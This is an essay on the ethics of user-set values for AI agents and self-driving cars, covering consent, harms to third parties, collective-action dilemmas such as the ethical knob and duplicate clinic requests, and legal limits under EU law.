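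Letting consent lapse can also do harm. An agent whose permission to buy presents runs out can ask again before the next birthday, but the user may owe a late fee if permission to pay the rent runs out unnoticed. For payments like rent, the agent should ask to renew permission well before it expires, and the user should decide at the start what happens if they don't answer.

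## Effects on other people: what a user's consent cannot cover

An agent can wrong other people even when its user has just renewed every permission. Suppose the user has agreed to hard bargaining over rent, and the agent invents a broken boiler to get a reduction. The agent wrongs the landlord, who did not agree to be deceived. Only the person who is owed a duty can release someone from it. A user can let an agent open the user's mail, because that privacy is the user's to give up, but cannot release the agent from its duty not to deceive the landlord.

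Pattison and colleagues, who argue for agents, accept this limit. They think agents should face the same limits as their users, so a platform may restrict agents to protect other people's privacy or to stop conduct that would be unlawful for the user, such as fraudulent misrepresentation or insider trading.

An agent doesn't need consent from everyone it affects. If it buys the last seat on a flight, other travelers are disappointed, but the user owed them nothing. The user can also mostly decide whether the agent is blunt with a landlord, because the landlord has no right to a warm tone. The agent may keep quiet about the highest rent the user would pay, since that is the user's own information. But the user can't authorize it to claim falsely that another landlord has made a better offer.

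Information about other people is harder to deal with. Suppose a user connects an agent to a family chat with a sister and four other relatives, and the sister has written there in confidence about an illness. The user could ask all five for permission, but if each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Asking everyone is even less practical for a mailbox, which may hold letters from 500 people. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the other relatives can't release the user from a promise to the sister. Limiting what the agent does with the chat is more practical. For example, it could look up the date of a family dinner but not store or repeat what the sister wrote about her health.

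### Who should set a self-driving car's values?

The fullest debate about user-set values that affect other people concerns self-driving cars. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this to an end-of-life decision, which doctors leave to the patient. A very old passenger might always choose to die to save a child, and a designer who sets one answer for everybody ignores that wish. Millar calls this "paternalism by design". He would still consult users only on choices serious enough to warrant it.

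*The ethics of driverless cars*, from Queen's University, reports a poll in which nearly half the respondents wanted the passenger to decide, a third preferred lawmakers, and about 12% chose the designers. Many who chose lawmakers wanted cars to behave in a standard way so that people would know what to expect.

Millar's comparison with medicine works only if the passenger chooses to hit the wall, because that passenger, like a patient who refuses resuscitation, gives up only their own life. A passenger who chooses to hit the child is deciding about someone else's life. Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar also accepts some limits, and thinks it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males.

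Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out how a personal setting might operate. Their imaginary knob turns from altruist to egoist and gives the passenger's life a weight *x*, which leaves 1 − *x* for the life of a person outside. The car swerves when

*x* × passenger's risk from swerving < (1 − *x*) × pedestrian's risk from going straight.

Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car multiplies the passenger's risk by *x* and the pedestrian's by 1 − *x*, then chooses the option with the lower result. An impartial car (*x* = 0.5) swerves, because 0.25 is less than 0.35. At *x* = 0.6 the car goes straight, because 0.28 is less than 0.30. If passengers value their own lives 99 times as highly as a stranger's, a car that uses their weighting will kill a pedestrian for certain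 to spare them a 2% risk of death.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting passengers control the knob. Courts may excuse a driver who saves their own life by harming another person, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger and may have no such excuse. Contissa and colleagues doubt, however, that the excuse would cover the passenger who avoids a 2% risk. They want the law to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and they think selfish settings should at least cost more to insure. They would also hold the manufacturer liable if the knob allows an illegal choice.

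### When everyone's preferred setting leaves everyone worse off

Even a legal degree of selfishness can harm the people who choose it. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had been selfish. In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) summarizes their example of three people in two cars, only one of which can be saved. If both cars minimize deaths, the car with one person in it is lost. If both protect their own passengers and either is equally likely to be lost, the expected number of deaths is (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5. Nobody knows in advance who will be riding alone, so each person's risk of dying rises from a third to a half.

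A payoff table shows why people would choose the selfish setting anyway. In a hypothetical town, every such accident forces a choice between one passenger and three pedestrians. Each year, a resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and so a three-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives a resident's chances of dying, in millionths.

| | Other cars minimize deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
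|---|---|---|
| Your car minimizes deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 3 |

The selfish setting lowers your own risk by one, whatever setting others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk rises from 1 to 3. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes Gogoll and Müller's conclusion that the government should require all cars to use the one setting that minimizes harm to everyone affected.

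Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found this conflict in online surveys of Americans. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another, people who imagined riding with a family member gave a median likelihood of 19 out of 100 of buying a car that minimized deaths, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. According to PBS's *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says*, Bonnefon compared this to taxes, saying it's great if everyone pays but not bad if everyone pays except you.

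A mandate might not solve the problem. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimize deaths. Self-driving cars could prevent many ordinary accidents, so a rule that discouraged people from buying them might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

These surveys date from 2015, when few people had experience of such cars, and they described deaths as certain. In a representative German survey, Krügel instead showed people traffic situations in which each maneuver carried risks. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. Most effects of personal agents on other people are closer to a small risk than to a certain death, so users may accept limits on agents more readily than Bonnefon's figures suggest.

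### Queues, haggling and hidden defects

A hypothetical clinic has 50 free appointments a week and 100 people who want one. It draws requests at random and gives nobody a second appointment. If each person's agent sends one request, everyone has a 50% chance. If one user says "do whatever it takes" and their agent sends ten requests while the others still send one, that user's chance rises to almost 100%. When every agent sends ten, that advantage disappears. If the staff also lose ten appointments' worth of time sorting out the duplicates, everyone's chance falls to 40%. But a user who alone went back to one request would cut their chance to about 5%.

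More generally, suppose a setting benefits its user by *g* and harms other people by a total of *L*. If everyone adopts it and is equally exposed to everyone else's agents, each person gains *g* and loses *L* on average, so everyone is worse off when *L* is greater than *g*. In the town with the selfish cars, *g* is 1 and *L* is 3.

Hard bargaining doesn't always meet this condition. If an agent talks down the price of a used bicycle by $20, the seller loses what the buyer gains, and someone who buys as often as they sell ends up where they started. Everyone loses only if the haggling also wastes something, for example, when two stubborn agents fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both sides.

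Hiding defects does more damage because it can harm honest sellers the agent never deals with, as well as the buyer it misleads. If agents routinely fail to mention cracked frames, buyers will offer less for every used bicycle, and some owners of sound ones will stop selling.

Thoma argues that individual users have reason to endorse a common setting when it would leave everyone better off. For example, all drivers could benefit if their cars followed a coordinated driving style that prevented traffic jams. A provider can notice such cases more easily than its users can, because it can see that thousands of agents are sending duplicate requests for appointments, while each user sees only whether they got one.

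But an agreement among users leaves out people who don't have agents. A patient who telephones the clinic once still has a 5% chance, without the benefit of sending ten requests. Someone who never rides in a self-driving car faces its risks only as a pedestrian. Bracanović makes the related point that a customer can presume a pizza courier agrees to deliver a pizza, but not to be run over to save the customer's car from a crash. The case for protecting such people has to rest on what users owe them, whether or not protecting them also benefits users.

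### Who sets the bounds?

Bracanović rejects mandatory settings as well as personal ones, because a state that programs cars to kill one person to save several also uses people who never agreed to it, and a majority vote doesn't make this right. Bracanović would instead give cars no rule for choosing between lives. But Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users even in regular traffic, so a simple rule like "hit the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem. Similarly, an AI agent without a value setting still has to choose which headphones to buy.

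The law can prohibit the worst settings without answering every dilemma. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which Kirchmair discusses in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics. That rules out the car that swerves only for males but leaves other dilemmas open. In 2023, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed tiered limits for language models, in which the law sets restrictions that nobody can change, providers may add their own, and users personalize the model within both.

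The second tier raises the worry that a few companies will impose their values on everyone. Haggling that is rude in one country is normal in another, and Jenkins and colleagues note that ideas of fairness, autonomy and acceptable risk also differ across legal systems and cultures. They argue that agents must state which conception of fairness they apply.

Even impartial rules can conflict with each other. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian if it goes straight, and a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by if it swerves. Going straight minimizes expected deaths (0.9 compared with 1.8). But under a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protects whoever would be worst off, the car should swerve, because nobody then faces a risk above 60%. A company that promises an agent "fair to everyone" has to choose between such rules,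 and some of its users will disagree with the choice.

Thoma describes two ways to stay neutral between reasonable views. One is to let people decide for themselves within their own sphere, which suits choosing a birthday present. The other is to find a principle that people with different views can all endorse, which suits managing the clinic's queue. A provider that wants to restrict a setting should therefore be able to say whose rights or chances the setting would damage. It could easily do so for duplicate requests, but would struggle to justify making every agent polite.

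### What users cannot switch on or waive

OpenAI's hard rules stop users from switching on help with catastrophic harm or lawbreaking. Users can currently override its principle on side effects, but those effects can also reach other people. A user who types "I don't care what else changes" can accept a risk to their own files, but not to a colleague's. The duty Solove describes, not to expose people to unreasonable risk, would still apply to the provider whatever the user had agreed to.

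European data-protection law also limits what a user's agreement can authorize. The GDPR exempts people who use information for purely personal purposes, such as keeping an address book, but not a company that processes the information for them. The company needs its own legal basis for handling the sister's messages, and the user's agreement doesn't count as the sister's. Jenkins and colleagues add that the GDPR provides safeguards around automated decisions, including human intervention in some cases. These protect the person the decision is about, so a landlord who lets an agent reject rental applicants can't waive those safeguards on their behalf.

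Some protections hold even if the user agrees to give them up. Consumers in the European Union usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, and a contract can't remove that right. Jenkins and colleagues explain that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, a contract can't exclude the maker's liability to an injured person under the directive. A setup screen that asks users to "accept full responsibility for everything the agent does" would therefore not cancel these rights, nor would it bind the landlord, who never saw it.
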